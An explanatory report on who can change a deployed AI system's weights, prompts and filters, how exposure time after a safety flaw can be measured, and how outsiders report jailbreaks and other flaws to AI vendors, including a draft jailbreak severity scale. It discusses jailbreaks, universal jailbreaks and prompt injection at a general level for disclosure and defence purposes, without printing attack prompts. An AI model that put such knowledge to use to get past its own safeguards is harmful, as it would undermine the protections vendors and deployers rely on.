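# Who can patch a deployed AI system, and how fast safety fixes arrive

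## What can be changed in a deployed AI system, and who can change it

A safety fix is any change that removes or reduces a harmful behaviour of an AI system already in use, whether or not it alters the AI model itself. It is similar to a security patch for ordinary software, where the maker corrects the code and sends out the corrected version. With AI systems, though, the product and the model are often made by different companies. The vendor is the company that developed the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in a product or service. Many deployers never hold a copy of the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies frequently adapt general-purpose models to particular fields. A flaw in one model can therefore appear in products that the vendor has never seen.

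Suppose a customer asks the chatbot on a pharmacy chain's website how much of a common painkiller she can take in a day, and it gives a dose that could damage her liver. A pharmacist sees the answer at six in the evening and needs to know who can stop the chatbot from repeating it that night.

The pharmacy can take the chatbot off its website. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can close the pharmacy's account, withdraw the model from everyone, or take milder measures. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists limits on who may use a model, how often, with which features and for which purposes. But none of these limits makes the chatbot give the next customer the right dose. Somebody has to change the part of the system that produced the wrong one, and who can do that depends on which part it is and where it runs.

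### The parts of a deployed system

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Changing them means training the model further or replacing it with another version. Fine-tuning is further training, typically on far fewer examples than the original training used.

The system prompt is text that the application places ahead of every conversation, with instructions such as "you answer questions for a pharmacy". A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Tool software lets the model do more than produce text, for example look up a product in a database or place an order. The application on the user's machine may be a web page or a phone app.

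The wrong dose could come from several of these. The model may have learned a wrong figure in training, in which case the fault is in the weights. The pharmacy's system prompt may tell the model to keep answers short, which led it to omit the warning about the daily maximum. Or the model may have looked up the dose in a product database where somebody had typed a wrong number, which the pharmacy can correct in a minute without involving the vendor.

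*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a commercial model service slightly differently, into five layers: the supply of the model, the engine that runs it, the interface that receives requests, the assembly of the text that the model receives, and the output. A vendor that sells access over the network operates the first three. The deployer operates the fourth, which combines the system prompt, the user's question, retrieved documents and tool results. As the deployer, the pharmacy therefore controls everything that goes into the model but cannot change how the model processes it.

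Even control over a model's input has limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither deployers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. A pharmacy could therefore tell such a model to send every dosage question to a pharmacist, but it could not override a hard rule. The model also may not follow instructions reliably. Zhou and colleagues point out that the system prompt, the user's words and any retrieved text all reach the model as one sequence of text fragments, and that nothing in current models enforces the priority of one over another. An instruction in the system prompt therefore makes a bad answer less likely but does not rule it out.

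### The forms of deployment

A hosted system runs on servers that the vendor or its cloud partner controls, and people use it over a network. Vendors commonly offer the same model both in their own apps and through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the company periodically updates the system prompt in its web, desktop and mobile apps, and that these updates do not apply to its API. A behaviour corrected this way would therefore be fixed for people using Anthropic's apps, but not for customers of a pharmacy that uses the model through the API.

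Cloud companies also resell models. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS runs its Bedrock service by copying each vendor's software into accounts that AWS owns and operates, and the vendor has no access to those accounts. The vendor can deliver a better model to AWS but cannot replace the old one itself. It also cannot see the logs, customers' questions or the model's answers, so it would not discover the painkiller answer on its own. Cohere (2025) describes a comparable arrangement for models it sells through partners, who host and manage the API. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* require customers to send support requests to the partner, so the pharmacist would have to contact the partner rather than the company that trained the model.

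Zhou and colleagues observe that a customer who buys through a reseller cannot verify which model the reseller serves without an additional mechanism. If the model is closed, the customer can only compare current answers with its own earlier samples to see whether they have changed. A deployer who is told that the corrected version is in place therefore has to rely largely on trust.

A pinned version is a fixed model version that a customer keeps using after newer ones appear. Deployers pin a version because they have tested their product against it and do not want the model to change. Pinning covers the model's weights, which the vendor could technically alter, but doing so would break its promise to keep them fixed. Safety classifiers that run alongside the model are separate from the weights, so the company hosting the model can still change them unless it has promised to freeze them too.

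When a model runs on a customer's own premises, either the customer or the vendor may manage the machines. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* says that the customer manages the infrastructure with guidance from the vendor. *Private Deployment* explains that the customer uses a licence key from Cohere to fetch containers, which are packages that hold the model and the software it needs. A new version takes effect only after the customer fetches and starts it. By contrast, Shirodkar (2025), announcing that Google's Gemini models would become available on customers' premises, described the underlying product as fully managed, with connected and isolated variants. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* likewise offers Google-managed hardware in the customer's data centre, so connected customers do not look after the machines themselves.

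Isolated servers, or "air-gapped" ones, have no connection to outside networks. Whoever manages them, somebody must carry each update in.

A model can also be built into a device such as a phone or a car. The device's maker is then the deployer, unless it also developed the model. The maker's updates may have to wait until the owner connects the device and accepts them. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, and whoever runs a copy decides what happens to it.

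The table shows the usual arrangement for each form. Contracts can change almost any entry, and one company may hold two roles. For a web page, "installs" only means reloading the page.

| Form of deployment | Model weights | System prompt | Safety classifiers | Tool software | Application on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own app, on the vendor's servers | Vendor | Vendor; user may add personal instructions | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor writes it, user installs it |
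| Vendor's API | Vendor; deployer may fine-tune a variant if the vendor offers that | Deployer | Vendor; deployer can add its own | Deployer; vendor for tools it hosts | Deployer writes it, user installs it |
| Resold by a cloud company | Vendor makes new weights, cloud company installs them | Deployer | Cloud company; deployer within set limits, or by adding its own | Deployer; cloud company for tools it hosts | Deployer writes it, user installs it |
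| Pinned version | Nobody while the pin holds; deployer can move to a newer version | Deployer | Vendor or cloud company; deployer can add its own | Deployer; vendor or cloud company for tools it hosts | Deployer writes it, user installs it |
| Customer's own servers, under licence | Vendor makes new weights, deployer installs them | Deployer | Deployer; vendor supplies new versions of its own | Deployer | Deployer writes it, deployer or user installs it |
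| Isolated servers | Vendor makes new weights; deployer, or the company that manages the servers, carries them in | Deployer | Deployer, or the company that manages the servers | Deployer | Deployer |
| Built into a device | Vendor makes new weights, deployer sends them, user may have to accept them | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer writes it, user installs it |
| Downloaded open weights | Deployer, or a user who runs a copy; vendor only by publishing a new version | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

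Deployers most often have to wait for somebody else when the change is to the weights. In the hosted forms, they have more freedom to change the parts they wrote themselves, which are towards the right of the table. Ordinary users control little beyond whether to install an update and whether to keep using the product, unless they download a model and run it themselves.

### Ability, permission and competence

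Saying that someone "can" patch a system may mean that they have the technical ability to change it, legal permission to change it, or the competence to change it well, which takes skill, computing power and tests. An update right combines the first two, so someone can hold a full update right and still patch the system badly.

Whoever controls the machines and files can usually change the system, but possessing them is not always enough. Zhou and colleagues describe methods that use protected hardware to keep a vendor's model secret even on the customer's own computer. The customer can switch off such a machine but cannot read or edit the weights. Vendors can also lose the ability to make changes. O'Brien and colleagues propose restrictions that work only while the developer controls access to the model, so they advise developers to keep that control and to be careful with partners who hold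 the weights.

Permission to change a deployed system comes from contracts, licences and law, and it can cover some changes but not others. Microsoft resells OpenAI's models with its own safety classifiers, which look for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, written for the classic version of its portal, every customer may make these filters stricter or more lenient within a range. Turning them off, wholly or in part, is technically possible but needs Microsoft's approval, which most customers do not have. A deployer who wants to block more content can therefore do so the same day. If a filter suppresses replies that would have sent a distressed person to a helpline, the deployer may relax the threshold without asking anyone, but may not remove the filter without approval.

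(The pharmacist gets little from these four categories, incidentally. A polite question about a painkiller is not violent, hateful or sexual, and on its face it has nothing to do with self-harm. Microsoft also lets customers add a list of blocked terms, so the pharmacy could block the painkiller's name and lose every harmless answer about it as well.)

Vendors also need permission to restrict a model, even though they own it. A deployer that has built a product on the model may object if the vendor restricts it without warning, and may have a contract that supports the objection. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers include the right to make such restrictions in their customer contracts before an incident occurs. Their 2023 paper is a proposal, not evidence of what vendors' contracts now contain.

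Competence is the scarcest of the three. Most organisations lack the specialised chips, data and engineers needed to train and run a large model, which is a large part of why they rent one. Knowledge is also scarce. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue that companies that modify other companies' models may know only part of how those models were developed. They may then weaken a safeguard without noticing, or notice but be unable to repair it because they have only API access. For example, a pharmacy might fine-tune a model on its own leaflets, with the vendor's approval and through the vendor's own service, and end up with a model that gives the right dose but refuses fewer dangerous requests. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data had this kind of effect.

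They also suggest that a company with the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its own modifications than one that works through an API. This seems right in that access to the weights makes more kinds of inspection and repair possible, but the company still needs people to carry them out. A small firm with a downloaded model may be worse off than one whose vendor employs a safety team.

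The vendor knows the model but may know nothing about the pharmacy's system prompt, its product database or how its customers phrase their questions. Williams and colleagues think it unlikely that original developers can predict or address the risks of every modification that others make. In the painkiller example, the pharmacist is the one who knows the correct answer, but she can't change the model's weights to include it.

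### Systems that only the vendor can upgrade

Only the vendor can upgrade a system when nobody else can make better weights for it and put them into service. The usual reason is that the vendor keeps the weights secret, either by holding them on its own servers or by giving them only to a cloud company that installs what it receives. A contract can also prevent upgrades by a customer who has the weights. Mistral AI, for example, attaches separate terms to subscriptions that include access to weights, and what a customer may do to the model depends on such terms. Even a customer with the weights and permission to change them may be unable to make useful changes if the training data, the test suites and the people who understand them all stay with the vendor.

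Who can change a deployed AI system depends on which part needs changing. A pharmacy that runs a chatbot on a vendor's model, for example, controls the system prompt but depends on the vendor to change the weights. Deployers can change much of what surrounds a model they cannot modify. They can also switch to a competitor's model, which removes the old flaw but requires them to test everything again. Of the published defences that Zhou and colleagues examined, every one that a customer could deploy alone worked on top of an unmodified API, and the rest needed the provider to act.

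A vendor that finds a flaw in an open-weight model it has released can publish corrected weights the same day, but it has no way to install them on other people's computers and often no way to know who has a copy. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their framework because the restrictions they discuss are largely unenforceable for such models.

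## Measuring the delay between a flaw and its fix

A vendor can publish corrected weights the day it learns of a flaw, while most copies in use may keep the flaw for months. The measured delay therefore depends on when the count starts and stops, and on how it includes copies that never receive the fix.

### From discovery to uptake

The delay has seven stages: discovery, report, triage, building the fix, testing, release and uptake. Different people control different stages, and in the painkiller example the pharmacy controls only some of them.

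Nobody controls discovery, because anyone who uses a system may find the flaw, including people who want to exploit it. Discovery can also take much longer than the later stages. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) covers the ordinary software packages that language-model projects rely on. The median time from when a security flaw was introduced to when it was publicly disclosed was 56.2 months. That period includes some repair time, since 68.9% of the flaws had a fix before disclosure.

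Whoever finds the flaw decides whether and when to report it. The recipient of the report controls triage, which means checking that the report is correct, judging how serious the flaw is and working out which part of the system causes it.

Whoever can change the faulty part builds and tests the fix. The vendor usually decides when to release new weights, though a cloud company that resells the model has to install them. Uptake is the share of running copies, or of usage, that has received the fix. In its own app, the vendor can give every user the fix at once. Elsewhere, uptake depends on deployers, device makers and users, who may want to run their own tests first.

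Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe much the same sequence for security flaws in ordinary software. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for a set time, often 90 days, so that the maintainer can release a fix first. That period runs from report to release and excludes the time taken to discover the flaw and to install the fix, so a vendor could meet every deadline and still have most of its users unprotected.

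### Exposure time

Exposure time is the time a flaw stays usable, weighted by the share of use still unprotected. Over a period of H days, the formula is:

exposure time = ∫₀ᴴ (1 − e·u(t)) dt

Here t is the number of days since somebody discovered the flaw, and H, the horizon, is the day the count ends. Uptake, u(t), is the share of use that has the fix on day t, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Wherever the fix is in place, it stops a share e of harmful cases, also between 0 and 1. Across all use on day t, e × u(t) is the share of harmful cases stopped, and 1 − e × u(t) is the share that still gets through. The integral adds up that remaining share from day 0 to day H.

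The result is measured in days. Ten days with no protection count the same as twenty days in which half of all use has a perfect fix.

The numbers in this example are invented. The pharmacist finds the wrong dose on day 0 and takes a day to report it. The vendor then spends two days on triage, three on building the fix, two on testing and one on release, so the fix comes out on day 9. The horizon is 365 days. The table shows four ways this could continue.

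| Invented case | Days before release | Added by slow or missing uptake | Added by an incomplete fix | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect fix reaches all users on day 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 days |
| Same fix, but 30% of use stays on a pinned version for 180 more days | 9 | 54 | 0 | 63 days |
| Fix reaches all users on day 9 but stops only 80% of harmful cases | 9 | 0 | 71 | about 80 days |
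| Perfect fix, but uptake starts on day 9, closes half the remaining gap every 60 days and never passes 70% | 9 | 166 | 0 | about 175 days |

When a perfect fix reaches everybody at once, the whole delay is the nine days between discovery and release, and the vendor's own work takes eight of them. The pinned version leaves 30% of use unprotected for 180 days, which adds 0.3 × 180 = 54 days, six times the delay before release. The incomplete fix lets through 20% of harmful cases for the remaining 356 days, which adds 0.2 × 356, or about 71 days.

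With slow uptake, u(t) is 0.7 × (1 − 2^(−(t−9)/60)) from day 9 onwards. The 30% of use that never gets the fix adds about 107 days, and the gradual updating of the other 70% adds about 60.

Faster work by the vendor would therefore help little in three of the four cases. Releasing the fix on day 5 instead of day 9 saves at most four days. Moving the pinned customers after 90 days instead of 180 saves 27 days, and a fix that stops 90% of harmful cases instead of 80% saves about 36 days.

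The horizon can also change the total. If the count runs for two years, the totals of 9 and 63 days stay the same, because nobody remains exposed in those cases. But the total for the incomplete fix rises to about 153 days, and the total for slow uptake rises to about 286. A comparison between two vendors means little unless both use the same horizon.

Exposure time can also give a rough count of harm. If the unfixed chatbot would give ten customers a day the wrong dose (another invented number), 63 days of exposure would mean about 630 wrong answers. This works for accidents because customers do not choose the faulty version. But someone who wants to misuse a model can look for a copy without the fix, and if 30% of use is on such copies, the fix on the other 70% may hardly hinder them. The formula therefore probably underestimates harm from deliberate misuse.

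### How complete a fix is

The value of e depends on the cases used to test the fix. If the pharmacist asks the same question again and gets the right dose, the fix seems complete, but a customer who words the question differently may still get the wrong dose.

Ordinary software has the same problem. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in plexus-utils, a code library that unpacks archive files. A malicious archive could make the library write files outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the project added a check that each file's path began with that folder's path. This stopped the reported attack, but the check compared only characters. If the chosen folder was called "target", a file bound for a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" also passed, because its path began with the same characters. The project closed this gap more than nine years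 later. Testing the 2016 fix against the reported attack alone would have given an e of 1.

Iranmanesh and colleagues built a repair system in which one AI agent writes a patch and another then attacks the patched program. In 41% of runs, the attacker found a different way to exploit the same flaw after the patch had blocked the original attack. AI wrote these patches, so the figure does not apply to human programmers. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw fully. That figure does not measure how many attacks each incomplete fix let through.

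The formula also simplifies by treating e as constant. If attackers learn to get around a fix, e falls and exposure rises again, even if uptake stays the same.

### What software research measured

Two studies from 2015 measured the uptake of fixes on real machines. Both are dated, but they show where delays arose in systems with many separate owners.

Thomas, Beresford and Rice (2015), in *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem*, used data from 20,400 Android devices whose owners had installed a research app. The app recorded which version of Android each device ran each day. The researchers matched these records against 11 critical vulnerabilities, security flaws that could give an attacker extensive control of a device. All 11 affected Android regardless of who made the phone.

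Between July 2011 and July 2015, an average of 87.7% of devices were vulnerable to at least one of the 11 flaws. This figure excludes devices that might have received a fix without a change of version number. Devices received an average of 1.26 updates a year.

An Android fix passed through several companies. Google built the system partly from outside projects, manufacturers adapted it to their phones, and network operators might test or change it before it went to users. The outside components were already about half a year old when Google first released them in Android.

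To find the main source of delay, Thomas and colleagues measured how quickly a new version spread after it first appeared on one phone of a given model. It reached half of all phones of that model within 30 days and 95% within 324 days. Across all models, new Android versions took 350 days to reach half of phones and 1,100 days to reach 95%. Since phones updated fairly quickly once their manufacturer had an update for them, Thomas and colleagues concluded that manufacturers caused most of the delay, rather than Google, network operators or users. They could not tell from the data why any particular phone had no update, so this is an inference, but the gap between 30 and 350 days is fairly strong evidence for it.

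Manufacturers also differed a great deal. The Galaxy Nexus phone received 49 different versions over the period, while the researchers saw only one on the Symphony W68. Buyers could not easily tell such phones apart in the shop, and Thomas and colleagues argue that this left manufacturers with little incentive to provide updates.

The second study, *The Attack of the Clones* by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in 10 Windows programs, including browsers, media players and Microsoft Word. The data covered five years and 8.4 million personal computers whose owners ran Symantec security software and had agreed to share data. For each group of flaws that one update fixed, the study estimated the share of computers still vulnerable each day. This share is 1 − u(t), so for a perfect fix the area under its curve is the exposure time.

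Vendors acted quickly, and patching began within a week before or after public disclosure for 77% of the vulnerabilities. Uptake was slower, with a median of 45 days for a patch to reach half of the vulnerable computers. Patches for Chrome, which updated itself automatically throughout the study, took 15 days to reach half and 246 days to reach 90%. For most of the other programs, patches rarely reached 90% before the study ended.

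Attackers often had a working method of attack, called an exploit, before most computers had the patch. For 54 vulnerabilities with a known exploit, Nappa and colleagues found that the median share of computers patched when the exploit first appeared was at most 14%.

An earlier study had found that 97% of active Chrome browsers had a new version within 21 days of its release. Nappa and colleagues attribute the difference between that result and their own mainly to what each study counted. The earlier study counted browsers that were visiting websites, while theirs also included installed programs that people rarely opened. Uptake looks faster when it is weighted by use than when every installed copy counts equally. But forgotten copies still matter for security. Nappa and colleagues demonstrated two attacks that could start an old version left on a computer.

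Uptake can also fall. Dumitraș (2015), a co-author of the study, explains in a summary that a patched computer becomes vulnerable again if its owner installs an old version or another program that contains the old code. A deployer who returns to an earlier model version would likewise bring back its flaws.

Neither sample was fully representative. Over half of the computers in the Windows study were in the United States, and all of them had security software. The Android app's data somewhat overstated how many people had recent versions, so the real situation was probably worse than the published figures.

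### What has changed since 2015

Some companies bypassed the slowest step in delivering updates. By 2015 Google had begun to update core Android components through its own Play Services software, without going through manufacturers or network operators. *Android Device Security Database Intro* (2020), a presentation that lists Thomas among its contributors, says that Android security "should now be in a better place" than in 2015, but this was an expectation because the new measurements were still in progress.

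Lbath and colleagues analysed a decade of public records, including the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, as AI tools became able to find them without human help, but the time from report to fix did not change noticeably. These results, from a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, suggest that finding flaws faster does not by itself get them fixed faster.

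It is less clear whether attackers have sped up. Lbath and colleagues saw no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack either. But the security company VulnCheck, cited in The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed exploitation fell from 120 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The two findings may differ because they draw on different records, and half a year is a short period. If VulnCheck is right, a slow rollout is riskier now than it was a year earlier.

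### What is known about AI models

No public dataset from 2025 or 2026 appears to record how long vendors take to fix flaws in AI models. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for an independent organisation to publish how long jailbreaks take to fix in each model (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). Jailbreaks are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers, and even in its experience vendors alone decide when to update their safeguards.

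The closest figures are for the software around the models. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* reports a median fix time of 25 days for flaws that developers fixed only after disclosure, and 15 days for the critical ones. These flaws are in program code, which a developer can correct line by line, so we can infer little from these figures about how long it takes to change a model's behaviour.

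*The AI Pentesting Pulse*, from Cobalt, a company that tests its customers' systems for security flaws, comes closer to measuring this delay. It puts the median time to resolve a high-risk finding in AI applications at 19 days in 2025 and 36 days in 2026. Customers had resolved only 38.4% of these findings, compared with 77.3% for APIs.

This median covers only flaws that were eventually fixed, so it can rise when customers close old, difficult cases. That may have happened here, since the share of resolved findings rose by 17 percentage points in the same year. In Cobalt's *One in five experienced an LLM security incident in the last year*, the company's chief technology officer blames the low resolution rate largely on problems inside the models, which customers' security staff often cannot fix themselves. Cobalt sells testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the explanation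 fits the division of control between deployers and vendors.

Most of what vendors publish about timing is promises. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 companies handle reports of flaws. Of the policies that mention AI, 65% give a concrete timeline for responding to a report. That response may be only an acknowledgement, and the policy does not show whether the company meets its timeline.

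Outsiders can estimate some of these quantities by sending the same harmful requests to a hosted model every day. The date the answers change is roughly when the fix was released, and the share of requests the fix stops is an estimate of e for those requests. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, so researchers who do this may be at legal risk.

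The dates before release are harder to get. A researcher who reports a flaw knows the date of the report, but only the vendor knows whether its own staff had already found the flaw, how long triage took and when the fix was ready. If the vendor found the flaw itself and never disclosed it, outsiders may not know it existed.

Outsiders can't measure how much of a model's total use has moved to a fixed version. A vendor can count the requests that go to each version on its own servers, and could publish each version's share without revealing its customers. When a cloud company resells the model, that company has the counts, but nobody has them for an open-weight model.

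## Reporting a flaw and getting the vendor to act

A vendor that finds a flaw in its own model can start work on a fix the same hour. When an outsider finds the flaw, their report has to go through several steps before the vendor decides to fix it, and it can fail at any of them.

### From a finding to a decision

The pharmacist first has to work out whom to tell. If the fault is in the model, somebody has to pass the report to the model's vendor, and a customer who noticed the same error may not know who that is. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a revised study of 264 AI companies, recommends that companies which build on another company's model either forward such reports or name the model and direct people to its vendor.

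She then needs a way to submit the report. The researchers found no reporting channel, not even a security email address, at 96 of the 264 companies (36%). Only 8% of model developers lacked a channel. Of all the companies, 40% ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports, and 16% accepted reports without paying. The remaining 8% offered little more than a contact address.

Vendors may attach conditions to reporting a flaw. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic both offer bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a researcher must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a working jailbreak is dangerous until the vendor fixes it. But Anthropic's agreement also covers jailbreaks it has already resolved, so the public can't learn how long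 the fix took unless Anthropic expressly consents.

Next, the vendor's staff try to reproduce the problem and decide whether it is the kind they accept. This is often fairly clear with ordinary software, for example when a stranger can read other customers' records, but a bad answer from a model is easier to dispute. Piao and colleagues collected the reasons that companies give for excluding AI flaws from their programmes. Seven companies wrote that the behaviour was expected of the model, eight that it had no demonstrable impact, five that such problems could not be reproduced reliably and four that the risk was low. Two excluded flaws because they could not be patched, although this has no bearing on whether the flaws are real.

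Finally, the vendor grades the report. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* leaves the grading to the company's "sole criteria and discretion" and sets rewards with an internal rubric. Gleave's organisation has personal contacts at several vendors, yet it finds that these vendors dispute the severity of its findings and do not guarantee that they will act on them.

When only the vendor can change the weights, its decision on whether to accept a flaw report also determines whether the weights get fixed. The vendor may have a reason to reject the report, because accepting it could cost money and embarrass the company.

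Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that vendors may also fear lawsuits. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known risk could later help a plaintiff prove negligence, which would give a company a reason not to acknowledge a report. This motive is plausible, but outsiders can't easily tell a company that fears liability from one with an overloaded inbox. Vendors also have a reason to fix flaws, since their customers may leave if they don't.

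### What vendors' policies accept

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 companies by how their published policies treat AI flaws.

| Group | Companies | Share | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | 9 actively encourage AI reports, 29 add AI to their ordinary lists, 8 offer a separate channel without rewards |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | 66 have their own policies that do not mention AI, 49 use a bug bounty platform whose form has a field for AI flaws |
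| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | 96 have no reporting channel of any kind, 7 refuse AI reports explicitly |

Nearly all the companies in the last group have no channel for reporting flaws, so the word "restrictive" makes them sound more hostile than they are. A company whose policy does not mention AI may also still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, has such a policy, yet it had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through its AI agent.

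Even a policy that covers AI may not cover the flaw in question. Vendors accepted reports of unauthorised access to data or functions in all 17 policy mentions, but reports of jailbreaks in only 3 of 11. The wrong painkiller dose would probably count as a hallucination, which is a false statement that a model presents as fact, or as harmful output. Vendors accepted hallucinations in 1 of 7 mentions and harmful output in 10 of 22, so the pharmacist's report would be less likely to be accepted than one about a leaked customer address.

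The same gap exists at companies that encourage AI reports. Piao and colleagues put Google and Meta among the nine most encouraging companies, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing a year later, list both among those that exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google says it excludes them because they need long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs users to the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a method of attack. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after learning from a few examples.

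The policies have also lagged behind AI incidents and research. Piao and colleagues compared them with academic research and 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures. Public reports of AI incidents go back to at least 2012. Tripadvisor was the first company to mention AI in its disclosure policy, in December 2018, and it did so to exclude its AI product. Researchers published the first model extraction attack, in which an attacker steals a model by querying it, in 2016. Google and Microsoft were the first companies to accept reports of such attacks, in 2023.

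Companies responded much faster to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. Asana, which makes office software, offered to consider reports of it in 2020, before ChatGPT made the problem widely known. Most other companies did so later. The years 2023 and 2024 account for 45% of the incidents in the comparison but 70% of the mentions of AI in disclosure policies.

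Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accept reports about such problems.

Piao and colleagues warn that this part of their study is less precise than the rest. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it over-represents harms that make good stories. A company may also have fixed flaws quietly under general rules long before those rules mentioned AI. A late policy therefore does not prove that fixes came late, but it does mean that outsiders had no assurance that anybody would read their reports.

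### When one flaw belongs to several vendors

Some jailbreaks work on models from more than one company. If a researcher reports one to a single vendor and that vendor fixes it, anybody who wants to misuse a model can switch to a competitor's. Universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, are the most worrying. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of these in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

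Other chatbots built on the same model share its flaws, so their owners would want to know about the wrong dose before the vendor has a fix.

Reporting a flaw to every relevant organization takes a lot of work. *FLARE-AI*, a paper that examined 12 reporting systems, found that each company and watchdog group used its own form and questions, and that recipients rarely passed reports on to each other. It is also unclear whether a researcher who has reported a jailbreak to one vendor under a non-disclosure agreement may legally tell another.

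Vendors could instead tell each other about flaws. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share vulnerabilities and threats that concern national security or public safety. The agreement presumably doesn't cover errors such as a wrong painkiller dose. The institute could not establish how much the companies use it, and found no public evidence that xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, takes part in any such exchange.

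### Proposals for better reporting

Piao and colleagues cite earlier work that called for standard report forms, legal protection for researchers and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced FLARE-AI, a tool based on some of these ideas, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It lets anyone describe a flaw once and sends the report to everyone who needs it. The paper behind it drew on advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. At launch, the tool was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

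One of the recipients is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's experts review each report that arrives through FLARE-AI and, when warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can also give the flaw a public identification number so that companies using the product learn about it.

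Barton-Cooper and Gleave want vendors to make four changes at once. Non-disclosure agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the vendor has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. The agreements should also let researchers inform governments and other affected vendors. Vendors should publish the rubric they use to grade jailbreaks, in enough detail for an outside expert to apply it. Reporting programmes should stay open all year and cover more kinds of harm. Vendors should routinely share jailbreak data and defences with each other.

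For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by one standard and notify all affected vendors at the same time. Vendors would then have a limited period to fix the flaw before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would also publish the missing figures on fix times.

A clearinghouse would take over grading from the vendor, but only the vendor could change the model. In ordinary software, an approaching publication date puts pressure on a slow vendor. This pressure is weaker for the most dangerous jailbreaks, because no responsible researcher would publish a method that helps people build a chemical weapon, and vendors know it. Publishing only that an unfixed jailbreak exists, and how long the vendor has known, might still embarrass the vendor into acting. Notifying all vendors at once also has a drawback. If one needs three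 months to fix the flaw and the others need a week, the researcher must either wait for the slowest vendor or expose its users by publishing the details.

Some evidence suggests that pressure changes how vendors take reports. Anthropic keeps its weapons programme closed, as described above, but in 2026 it opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks in its Fable 5 model. The channel pays nothing, but anyone can use it without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities.

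### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Around the start of July 2026, in connection with the return of Fable 5, Anthropic also published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale grades only jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

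The level depends on four scores, which the draft calls axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps secret gets zero.

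The grader adds the scores to get a provisional level, which can then go up but not down. The grader can raise it if, for example, the output is dangerous in itself, no fix is expected soon, or the jailbreak could be combined with other known flaws. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is a CJS-0, whatever its other scores. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale: a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack (CJS-4), and help with a harmless database attack from common tutorials (CJS-0).

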